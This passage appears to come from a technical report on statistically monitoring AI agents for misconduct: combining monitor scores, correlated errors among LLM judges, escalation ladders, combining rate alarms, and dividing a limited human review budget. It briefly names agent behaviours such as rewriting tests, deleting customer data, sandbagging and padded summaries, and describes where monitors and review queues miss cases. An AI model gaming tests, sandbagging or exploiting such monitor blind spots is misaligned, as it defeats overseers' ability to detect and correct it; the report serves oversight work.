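Here s₁ to s_m are the monitors' scores and the weights b come from labelled transcripts. If the signals are independent yes-or-no flags, this formula can reproduce the joint likelihood ratio exactly. When two signals largely repeat each other, the fit gives them less combined weight than their separate ratios would. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* cautions that the resulting ranking is optimal only if the model describes the risks correctly.

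A plain weighted sum misrepresents the two correlated monitors. L is 0.09 with no flags, 16 with one and 224 with both, so the first flag multiplies the odds by about 180 and the second by about 14. A weighted sum of two equally good flags would multiply the odds by the same amount each time. Adding a term for "both flagged" fixes this for one pair. But 20 monitors form 190 pairs, almost as many as a year's confirmed cases, and a model with that many free weights would fit noise in the sample. A small decision tree or neural network can also learn such interactions, but it is limited by the same shortage of cases.

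With so few cases, I would not trust an elaborate combiner.

*Optimising classification of Parkinson's disease* found that adding a test reduced accuracy at one setting, even with 835 patients and 887 healthy controls. Plain logistic regression is a safer starting point, with extra terms only for pairs of monitors known to overlap. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* also uses logistic regression to estimate risk scores.

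The combined score is itself a monitor score, so the company can set its threshold on clean transcripts as it would for a single monitor. Those transcripts must be separate from the ones used to fit the weights. The guarantee on false positives then holds even if the weights are badly wrong, although bad weights lower recall.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Most monitors are language models, which often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture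 agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow. Upgrading every monitor to the strongest available model would therefore improve each one but could make their remaining errors more alike.

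One way to express the loss is as an effective number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on similar tasks and found they were worth only about two independent votes.

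A majority vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. Kohli tried cleverer ways of weighting the votes, some of which used the correct answers, and the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

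Average correlation also does not determine how often every model fails at once. If three monitors each miss half of all cases and no two are correlated, all three may miss the same case a quarter of the time or never, depending on how their misses overlap. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine this rate, and measures it directly for 67 models. All of them failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.1% predicted from their pairwise correlations, though that estimate rests on only 17 problems. If a company flags a transcript when any monitor does, the cases that every monitor misses limit its recall.

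Building monitors on several model families instead of one has only a small measured benefit. In Kohli's panel, the two same-family pairs had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 across families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. Nine judges would be equivalent to 2.0 independent votes at a correlation of 0.44 and 2.2 at 0.39. Judgments from several prompts given to one model are probably more correlated than those from two models of the same family, so agreement among them should count for even less.

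Gorbett and colleagues also found that mixing families lowered the correlation between errors, from 0.36 to 0.26 for one type of activation probe. The share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. But those probes had high error rates, so they often erred together by chance. For monitors with a 1% false positive rate, nearly all joint false flags come from correlation, and the same reduction from 0.36 to 0.26 would remove 27% of them. Mixing families could therefore be more worthwhile for rare misconduct than these experiments suggest, if monitors' correlations respond similarly.

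Reading a model's internal activity does not by itself make errors independent. Gorbett and colleagues found that two probes jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' own yes-or-no answers at matched acceptance rates. The probes did better because they were more accurate, as their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers. The study paired probes with probes and answers with answers, so its results don't show how much a probe adds to a monitor that reads text.

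A monitor may also share blind spots with the agent it checks. Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Their judges marked answers to exam questions, which is quite different from detecting misconduct. The analogous danger in monitoring is that a monitor accepts an agent's mistaken belief that it had permission.

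Some evidence points to less overlap. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as checkers of agents' work and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. The correlation this implies depends on how often the models err. Suppose overlap is the number of items both models misjudged divided by the number that at least one misjudged. An overlap of 20% then implies a correlation of about 0.3 if each model errs on 5% of items, but only about 0.05 if each errs on 30%.

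Choosing panel members carefully helps somewhat. Li and colleagues took small panels chosen for accuracy and replaced at most two members with individually weaker ones that made different mistakes. The panels became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks, although the gain was modest on most. A monitoring team should measure error correlation on its own labelled transcripts, separately for bad and clean ones, because it can't be determined from model names or general benchmarks.

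### An escalation ladder

A company can't afford to run its best monitor on every transcript, so it arranges checks in a ladder. A cheap check reads everything, a costlier one reads what the cheap check flags, and people see what remains. OpenAI's four-layer system follows this general pattern. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two automated checks, the average cost per transcript is

c₁ + P(first check flags) × c₂

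Böttcher and Felder show that when an alarm requires both flags, the order of the checks affects the cost but not the accuracy. Suppose the cheap check costs 1 unit and the expensive one costs 100. Running the expensive check on all 1,000,000 transcripts would cost 100 million units. Running the cheap check first, with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, reduces the total to about 2 million.

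The ladder saves resources but lowers recall, because the second check never runs on a case that the first one missed. If both have 80% recall and err independently, the ladder catches only 64% of cases. The first check should therefore have a looser threshold than it would if used alone. If loosening it gives 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the ladder catches 76% of cases and uses about 6 million units, still a small fraction of what running the second check on everything would use.

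Later stages correct fewer mistakes when their errors are correlated with those of earlier stages. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two classifiers as the first stage of a ladder for grading written work. Uncertain cases went to language models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much. When one classifier was confidently wrong, the language models repeated its answer 96% of the time. Independent errors would have produced 50% agreement. The main benefit of the ladders was lower cost. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, no ladder using the fast language models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points.

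A second check should therefore use different evidence where possible. If a language model reading an agent's summary flags that the agent may have rewritten the tests, a program can compare the test files from before and after the run. A larger language model reading the same summary is more likely to repeat the first model's mistake.

Signals of severe behaviour should bypass the combined score. If an agent appears to have deleted customer data, low scores for deception and reward hacking should not prevent the transcript from being reviewed. The monitors for severe behaviours should check every transcript, including those the initial check clears, and send their flags directly to a person or an emergency response. At the 0.0025% false positive rate considered earlier, four such monitors would add about 100 false flags a week, so the company can use this approach only for a short list of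 behaviours.

### Combining evidence about rates

For rate alarms, the signals are weekly test results instead of scores on a transcript. Each metric gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which its rate exceeds the baseline. Stouffer's method adds the z-scores and divides by the standard deviation of their sum. With k metrics and a correlation r_ij between metrics i and j, this gives

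z = (z₁ + … + z_k) / √(k + 2 × sum of r_ij over all pairs)

Stouffer's method adds the z-scores and divides by the standard deviation of their sum, which is √k for k independent metrics. Two independent z-scores of 2 therefore combine to 2.83, with a p-value of 0.002. At a correlation of 0.8 they combine to 2.11, with a p-value of 0.018, which is barely stronger evidence than one metric alone (0.023). *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) shows that Stouffer's method gives the most powerful test in a simple example with two z-scores, and warns that ignoring dependence can badly distort the false alarm rate. At a correlation of 0.8, a test of two metrics that wrongly assumed independence would raise false alarms 1.8% of the time instead of the intended 0.25%.

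With 20 metrics there are 190 correlations, but the company needs only their total, which it can estimate by adding up the 20 z-scores in each baseline week and measuring how much the sum varies. This is much easier than estimating each correlation separately, as Hotelling's chart requires.

Fisher's method combines p-values through their logarithms:

X² = −2(ln p₁ + … + ln p_k)

If nothing has changed and the k tests are independent, Fisher's statistic X² follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Fisher's method responds more strongly than Stouffer's to one very small p-value. For independent p-values of 0.0001 and 0.5, it gives a combined p-value of 0.0005, while Stouffer's gives 0.004. For the two z-scores of 2, Fisher's method gives 0.004 if they are independent. Brown's correction widens the chi-squared distribution to allow for correlation, and at a correlation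 of 0.8 it raises the result to about 0.018. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* (Cinar and Viechtbauer, 2022) compared several corrections on simulated genetic data and found Brown's the most robust.

The Cauchy combination needs no estimate of the correlations. It converts each p-value into tan(π(0.5 − p)), averages the results to get T, and converts back:

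combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

When nothing has changed, each converted value follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The average of several Cauchy values has the same distribution as a single one if the values are either independent or exact copies of one another, so the method is exact in both cases, as *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) explains. Between these extremes, *Cauchy combination test* (2018) proves that small combined p-values remain approximately right for correlated, normally distributed measurements. *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2021) extends the approximation to several other forms of dependence.

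If the other 15 p-values were all 0.5 in the week whose five smallest were 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.04, the Cauchy combination would give 0.006, slightly below the 0.008 from multiplying the smallest p-value by 20. The smallest p-values largely determine the result, and agreement between metrics does little to lower it. For example, two p-values of 0.023 combine to 0.023. P-values near 1 also cause a problem for monitoring, because the method converts them to large negative numbers. A metric that fell sharply, with a p-value of 0.9996, would exactly cancel the one at 0.0004.

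### When e-values can be multiplied

E-values can be combined without an approximation. The average of several e-values is always an e-value, however they depend on one another, because each has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, and so does their average. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes this ease of combination as an important advantage over p-values.

Multiplying e-values gives much stronger evidence but is not always valid. Suppose a bet pays $20 with probability 1/20 and nothing otherwise, so its average payout is $1. Two copies of the bet always win together, so their product pays $400 with probability 1/20, for an average of $20. The product is not an e-value, and treating it as one would count the same evidence twice.

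*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives the usual conditions for multiplying e-values. Either they are independent, or each has an average of at most one given all the earlier ones. The second condition lets an e-process multiply likelihood ratios from successive weeks, provided each week's bet is fair whatever happened before. Multiplication can also be valid under some forms of negative dependence, which *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) examines. Metrics measured on the same transcripts in the same week usually satisfy none of these conditions, so the company should average across metrics and multiply only across time.

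Averaging loses power when only one metric has changed. If the other 19 e-values are zero, the changed metric's e-value must reach 400 to raise an alarm at the 5% level, the same threshold as in the e-value form of Benjamini-Hochberg. Weights fixed in advance can again lower this threshold for severe metrics.

### One index or separate alarms

All these methods could produce a single index of misbehaviour. An index gives managers one number to act on and needs only one threshold. Like any global alarm, it can also detect a broad change that is slight in each metric. However, averaging can hide a single alarming metric. The same concern applies to the index that England's hospital regulator built from many indicators of risk.

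Two hypothetical weeks of monitoring 20 metrics show how much the choice of method matters. In the first week, one metric is five standard deviations above its baseline and the other 19 are exactly at theirs. In the second, all 20 are one standard deviation above their baselines.

| Combined p-value | One metric at 5 | All metrics at 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stouffer, independent metrics | 0.13 | 0.000004 |
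| Stouffer, every correlation 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Cauchy | 0.000006 | 0.16 |
| Smallest p-value × 20 | 0.000006 | 1 |

Stouffer's method misses the change in a single metric, even though that metric alone would be overwhelming evidence. The Cauchy combination detects that change but misses the rise across many metrics. Correlation further weakens the case for an averaged index, because with a pairwise correlation of 0.3, averaging the 20 metrics gives only as much information as averaging three independent ones.

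An index that counts only rises, so that improvements can't cancel them, still dilutes a large rise in a single metric. If the other 19 metrics are independent and vary as usual, one metric at five standard deviations above its mean raises the index by only about 1.8 of the index's standard deviations on average. Giving severe metrics more weight reduces this dilution but makes the index worse at detecting broad changes.

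The objection rules out using an averaged index as the only alarm, so each severe metric should keep its own alarm. If the index uses half of the 5% error budget, the significance level for each of the four severe metrics falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of detecting a rise of three standard deviations falls from 75% to 66%.

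## Dividing a limited budget of human reviews

The company can review 500 transcripts a week. Cases are most common among flagged transcripts, but reviewing only those would not show how many cases the monitors miss. Of 500 flags chosen at random from one of the invented monitors, about four would be real. If the company instead drew its 500 weekly transcripts from all traffic, reviewers would find one case of that behaviour about every 20 weeks.

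### What flagged transcripts leave out

Reviewing flagged transcripts measures precision but not recall, which also depends on the cases the monitor missed. If the monitor flagged 80 real cases, recall is 80% when it missed 20 others and 8% when it missed 920, and reviewers who read only flagged transcripts can't tell which is true. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), which evaluates software that labels grievances in text, therefore uses three separate samples. Flagged sentences give precision, unflagged sentences show what the software misses, and a random sample of all sentences gives the base rate. Pooling the first two samples in arbitrary proportions produces a score that doesn't estimate any meaningful quantity.

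Medical researchers call the resulting error **verification bias**. A test looks better or worse than it is because its result influenced who got the definitive check. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cases among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the scan caught about 57% of all cases.

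The correction is unstable because it multiplies a few missed cases by a large number. In the same example, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the 40 would raise the corrected recall from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a cervical cancer study that reported a corrected recall of 100%, which one missed case would have lowered to 70%.

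The usual correction also assumes that the test result alone determined which cases were checked. With 20 monitors, people may read a transcript because a different monitor flagged it. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to several screening tests that jointly determine who gets verified. No such formula covers transcripts that a reviewer opens on a hunch. The company should therefore record why it selected each transcript, and choose some of the unflagged ones at random. OpenAI's monitoring includes a 5% random sample.

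### No cases in n reviews

If reviewers read n random transcripts and find no case, the 95% upper limit on the base rate π is about 3/n. This is called the **rule of three**. It follows from the calculation used earlier for the smallest calibration set, since the chance of finding no case falls to 5% when π is about 3/n.

After 500 clean reviews, the upper limit on the rate is 3/500, or 0.6%, which allows for up to 6,000 cases in a million transcripts. Lowering it to 100 cases would take 30,000 clean reviews, or the whole review budget for 60 weeks. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size would contain three cases on average and would have only a 5% chance of containing none. If the company wants the limits for all 20 behaviours to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, the Bonferroni correction replaces the 3 with about 6, which doubles each limit.

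*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing drug safety, recommends the rule of three for trials that report no harm, and tells readers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked. The same question applies to a quiet monitor. Suppose people read every flag from a week's n transcripts and none is real. A monitor with recall r produces real flags at a rate of πr, so the rule of three limits πr, and the limit on the base rate is

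π ≤ 3 / (n × r)

For a million transcripts, the quiet week is consistent with up to about 4 cases if recall is 80%, and up to 30 if recall is 10%. If the monitor reads only 0.2% of the traffic and catches 80% of the cases there, the limit is 1,875. If nobody has measured recall, the quiet week sets no upper limit on the number of cases. Measured recall is uncertain, so the company should divide by its lower confidence limit. If the limits for recall and for the flags each have 95% confidence, the combined result has at least 90% confidence.

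Veterinary authorities face this problem when they declare a region free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test. The sample-size formulas in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* all allow for tests that miss infected animals.

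It is tempting to skip the reviews and work backwards from the flag rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

π = (flag rate − f) / (r − f)

where f is the false positive rate. In the invented week, a flag rate of 1.0079% gives the right answer of 100 cases if the company knows that f is exactly 1%. If it believes f is 0.99%, the estimate is 227 cases, and if it believes f is 1.01%, the estimate is −27. This happens in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to four rates using only three human labels of the kind needed to estimate f, and three of the corrected rates fell below zero.

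### Sampling by score

A better design draws from every part of the score range at known rates. For one behaviour, suppose the company divides the week's transcripts into three groups, or strata: 10,000 flagged transcripts, of which 0.8% are bad; 90,000 just below the threshold, of which 0.02% are bad; and 900,000 others, of which 0.0002% are bad. The stratified estimator scales up the result from each group:

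estimated cases = sum over groups of N_h × x_h / n_h

where N_h is the number of transcripts in group h, n_h the number reviewed and x_h the number found bad. Equivalently, each reviewed transcript counts N_h/n_h times, which is one divided by its probability of selection. Statisticians call this an **inverse-probability weight**. It removes the bias from reading some groups more heavily than others, as Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, show for sampling rates fixed in advance.

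**Neyman allocation** is the division of reviews that minimises the variance of this estimate. It makes n_h proportional to N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the share of bad transcripts in the group. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes the principle as giving more of the sample to groups whose outcomes vary more. For the three groups, the products are about 891, 1,273 and 1,273, which divides the 500 reviews like this:

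| Group | Transcripts | Cases | Reviews | Weight of each review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 80 | 130 | 77 |
| Near the threshold | 90,000 | 18 | 185 | 486 |
| Others | 900,000 | 1.8 | 185 | 4,865 |

The estimated number of cases then has a standard error of about 154, compared with 447 for a simple random sample of 500. Dividing the reviews equally among the groups gives 156, so the company does not need to know the rates precisely. Proportional allocation, which would review 5, 45 and 450 transcripts, gives 445, barely better than the simple random sample.

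This last result differs from the advice of Liu and colleagues, who recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups. They were estimating common outcomes, such as which of two answers people prefer. For those, proportional sampling already improves the estimates a good deal, and departing from it is risky. When they used an automated judge's uncertainty to allocate labels for 19 question-answering systems, the change in mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% fall to a 71.7% rise. In the worst case, the judge's scores showed almost no uncertainty about its highest-scoring group, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, even though people rejected 23% of its answers.

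In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), an approximate Neyman rule beat equal and proportional allocation at nearly all budgets on a multiple-choice test. A smaller model from the same family supplied the uncertainty estimates. Getting estimates this way is easier than guessing how often misconduct occurs in unread transcripts.

Even with the best allocation, the standard error of a weekly estimate is larger than the 100 cases being estimated. Averaging the weekly estimates over a year reduces the standard error to about 21, which is useful for setting a baseline, but a year is too slow for an alarm.

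### Low variance without assurance

The allocation gives 185 reviews to the 900,000 transcripts that look safest. If all 185 are clean, the rule of three puts the upper limit at 3/185 of the group, or about 14,600 missed cases. The calculation that produced the standard error of 154 assumed fewer than two cases there. Neyman allocation is efficient if the assumed rates are right, but 185 clean reviews are far too few to check them.

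A standard error calculated from the sample would often understate the uncertainty. In about 96% of weeks, the reviewers would find no case in either unflagged group, and the usual formula would give both groups a standard error of zero. In about a third of weeks, they would find no case among the flagged transcripts either, so the company would report zero cases with a standard error of zero. In the rare week when a reviewer does find a case in the largest group, that one transcript adds 4,865 to the estimate.

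Moving all 500 reviews to the largest group would still leave an upper limit of 5,400 missed cases a week. Pooling 185 reviews a week over a year lowers the limit more, to about 280 cases a week on average, provided the reviews find no missed cases and the sampling stays random all year. The company should report this upper limit next to the estimate.

### Twenty behaviours at once

A person who reads a transcript to check for one behaviour can check for the other 19 with little extra work. A random sample of 100 transcripts can therefore provide 100 reviews for each behaviour, instead of the five each would get if the reviews were split evenly. Pinterest similarly uses one daily sample to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules, with separate figures by country, age of content and part of the service (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence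 of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

With 100 random reviews a week, the company would find about ten cases a year across all 20 behaviours. If the monitors had flagged eight of the ten, the 95% interval for their average recall would run from 44% to 97%. This estimate is crude, but it comes from real cases instead of constructed ones.

Reviews of flagged transcripts are harder to share across behaviours, because the monitors mostly flag different transcripts, and one flagged for cheating may be no more likely than any other to contain sandbagging. The company therefore has to divide the other 400 reviews among the behaviours, and the best division depends on what it wants to minimise. Suppose a behaviour has severity weight w, and its estimated rate has variance σ²/n after n reviews. Allocating reviews in proportion to σ√w minimises the weighted sum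 of the variances, while allocating them in proportion to σ² minimises the largest variance (the worst-case criterion).

Suppose four behaviours are severe, with a weight of 16, and the other 16 have a weight of 1. One of those 16 has a poor monitor that triples its σ. The three rules give:

| Reviews for | Each severe behaviour | Each ordinary one | The one with the poor monitor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
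| Equal | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Severity-weighted | 47 | 12 | 35 |
| Worst-case | 14 | 14 | 129 |

The worst-case rule assigns almost a third of the reviews to a minor behaviour because that behaviour's monitor is bad. It would make more sense to fix the monitor. Severity weighting is the better default, and the square root keeps it from leaving too few reviews for the minor behaviours, since a weight 16 times as high brings only four times as many reviews.

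These rules are for estimating rates. To catch cases, the next review should go to the transcript where the probability of misconduct times the harm a review could prevent is highest. A transcript with a 10% chance of deleted customer data may deserve review before one with a 50% chance of a padded summary. The number of severe alarms varies from week to week, so some reviews should be reserved for them. At the strict threshold considered earlier, with recall down to 10%, the four severe monitors would raise about 140 flags a week, 40 of them real. Reserving 160 reviews would cover all the flags in about 95% of weeks. After 100 random reviews, that leaves 240, or 15 for each of the other 16 behaviours, plus any reserved reviews left over.

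### Stretching human labels with automated ones

Automated labels cost little, so a company could have a language model label everything and use people to correct its errors. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for this, which estimates the prediction error from human labels and subtracts it. For a rate, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimator in a form equivalent to

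estimated rate = λ × (average automated label on unreviewed transcripts) + average of (human label − λ × automated label) on reviewed transcripts

The first term uses the large unreviewed set, and the second corrects the first. The number λ sets how much weight the automated labels get, and at λ = 0 the formula is the average human label. If the reviewed transcripts are a random sample of the same traffic and λ is fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even when the automated labels are biased. With a suitable λ, the estimate's variance is also no higher than with human labels alone.

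*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the share of human labels saved is about R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the automated ones explain. For a rare behaviour with yes-or-no labels, R² is roughly recall times precision. One of the invented monitors has 80% recall and 0.8% precision, so R² is about 0.6% and the method saves 3 reviews out of 500. A second-stage monitor with the same recall and 76% precision would have an R² of 61%, so about 195 reviews would give an estimate as accurate as 500 reviews would without the method.

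Using the weak labels at full strength (λ = 1) would make the variance about 100 times that of human labels alone, because of the invented monitor's false flags. *PPI++* (2023) warns of this problem and chooses λ from the data to limit it. In the experiments of *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the original method with a cheap predictor made confidence intervals 5.3% worse on average, while *PPI++* with the same predictor made them 4.6% better.

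Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, also let the predictions decide which items people label. In their estimator,

estimated rate = (1/N) × sum over all transcripts of [g_i + (y_i − g_i) × ξ_i/q_i]

g_i is the automated prediction for transcript i, y_i is the human label, q_i is the probability of review, and ξ_i is 1 if the review takes place and 0 otherwise. On average ξ_i/q_i equals 1, so the correction has the right size even though people read only a few transcripts. Every transcript needs a known, positive chance of review. The confidence intervals also need a sample large enough for the normal approximation to hold. Zrnic and Candès make q_i proportional to the predicted size of the error, so people read mostly the transcripts about which the model is unsure. Setting every q_i to the same value gives prediction-powered inference.

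When a model is confident and wrong, few reviews go to the cases it misses, and the few missed cases that reviewers do find carry very large weights. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) notes that poor uncertainty scores can make active estimates very noisy. The problem is clearest with rare events. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested three score-guided methods on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so in 63% to 82% of runs, compared with 92% for uniform sampling.

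The initial model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that when a sample includes none of those 39, the estimate is too low and the interval too narrow, because the data look less variable than they are. They had a base rate of 0.15% and about 3,560 labels. The company's behaviours are 15 times rarer and it has only 500 reviews, so it should not rely on such intervals for a single week.

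Score-guided sampling can still work with enough labels. Pinterest samples items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, and a language model then labels 10,000 to 100,000 of them a day for each policy. Dobi and colleagues report that these samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. Favouring risky items too strongly makes the estimates less precise. In their simulation, sampling by the fourth power of the score made intervals 2.9 times as wide as sampling by the score itself.

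Sampling by score group gives the company most of the benefit and is simpler. After Liu and colleagues divided items into ten score groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%.

### Catching cases or learning rates

Tax audits provide the most instructive evidence on this choice. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits returns that look likely to owe money. In a separate programme, it audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to discover new kinds of non-compliance. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) asked whether one set of audits could serve the purposes of both programmes.

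They replayed the random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which the true result of every return was known. Each year an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, received the results a year later, and estimated the average adjustment for all taxpayers. In the first two years it chose returns at random. The researchers repeated this 20 times on different subsets of the data.

The greedy rule always chose the returns with the highest predicted adjustment and used the same prediction model to estimate the average. A second rule chose about 90% of its returns this way and the rest at random. The proposed method, adaptive bin sampling, grouped returns by predicted risk, drew more heavily from the riskier groups and applied inverse-probability weights.

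| Selection rule | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Greedy | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with 10% random | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Greedy selection recovered more than three times as much money as random selection, but its estimates for the population were biased. Adaptive bin sampling removed nearly all of the bias and recovered only about 5% less money. However, its estimates varied so much that they were typically further from the truth than those from greedy selection. Combining bias and standard deviation gives a typical error of about 31% for adaptive bin sampling, 19% for greedy selection and 10% for the mixture with 10% random audits.

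Henderson and colleagues still prefer the unbiased method, because government estimates need a guarantee and nobody using a biased system can tell from within it how large the bias is. Averaging over several years also reduces noise but not bias. The mixture is attractive for an AI company that wants to catch misconduct and keep an unbiased baseline, if the random part supplies a separate estimate. Regulators that target hospital inspections by risk face a similar choice.

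The sizes of these effects will not be the same for the company. Nearly half of the randomly chosen returns had an adjustment of at least $200, so every batch of random audits gave the model something to learn from. The company's 100 random reviews would usually contain no misconduct of any kind, so they would provide much less new information, but they are just as necessary as a check.

### When reviewers make mistakes

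All of these calculations treat the human label as the truth. But people who look for rare things tend to miss them, as psychologists know from radiology and airport baggage screening. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed such cells, individual students missed 51.1% of them. Majority votes of seven did slightly worse, because voting amplifies the more common answer, which here was wrong.

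In the company's flagged queue, fewer than 1% of transcripts are bad. If reviewers miss half of the real cases, a monitor with 80% recall gives a combined recall of only 40%, and the real cases that reviewers miss are wrongly counted as false alarms. At the same miss rate, the rule-of-three limit on missed cases doubles from 14,600 to about 29,200.

Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. A fifth of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. People also labelled images with known answers and received feedback on those. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells instead of a fifth, people missed fewer real cases but raised more false alarms. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also helped. When a fifth of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, groups of nine missed 28% of cases by voting, but only about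 9% when the researchers averaged their probabilities and recalibrated them against the images with known answers. The false alarm rate rose only to around 3%.

A company could copy this by placing constructed cases in the review queue and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This would measure the reviewers' recall as well as improve it. The constructed cases use up reviews and must stay out of the rate estimates, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because an agent's transcript may take many minutes to judge, while a cell image takes seconds.

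Wrong confirmations matter most in the random sample. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1 clean transcript in 1,000, the group of 900,000 adds about 900 false cases to an estimate that should be near 100. According to Dobi and colleagues, Pinterest has experts recheck the violations that contribute most to a suspicious rise before accepting the rise as real. A second reviewer can check every confirmed case from the random sample, because there will be so few.

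Agreement between reviewers is a poor check on quality when cases are rare. Two people who each confirm 1% of transcripts at random will agree 98% of the time. A more useful measure is how often a second reviewer, who hasn't seen the first verdict, confirms the same cases. Reviewers shouldn't see the monitor's verdict either. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the automated judge's answer, which biases human labels towards that answer. Persistent disagreement may mean that the definition is unclear, for instance about whether an agent that skips a failing test has cheated. In that case someone has to rewrite the definition, because more votes won't settle the question.

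### When the queue is full

Under the division above, each of the 16 ordinary behaviours has 15 reviews for about 10,000 flags. If reviewers start with the highest scores, the effective threshold is the 15th-highest score of the week, however low the official threshold is. They can confirm at most 15 of the 100 cases, so recall after review is at most 15%, even though the monitor's recall is 80%. If they pick flags at random instead, they will find a case about once every eight weeks.

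*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* accounts for the review budget by scoring the highest recall achieved within a fixed false positive rate. Its limit of 10% would mean about 100,000 false flags a week for the company, which can handle only 15 for each ordinary behaviour. Recall measured at that limit would be a very poor guide to what the company's reviewers would catch.

The effective threshold can also change without anyone adjusting a setting. If traffic doubles while the number of reviewers stays the same, the 15th-highest score rises and less serious-looking cases are no longer reviewed. In a queue shared by all the monitors, an update that inflates one monitor's scores can push out cases of every other behaviour, which is a good reason to give each monitor its own quota.

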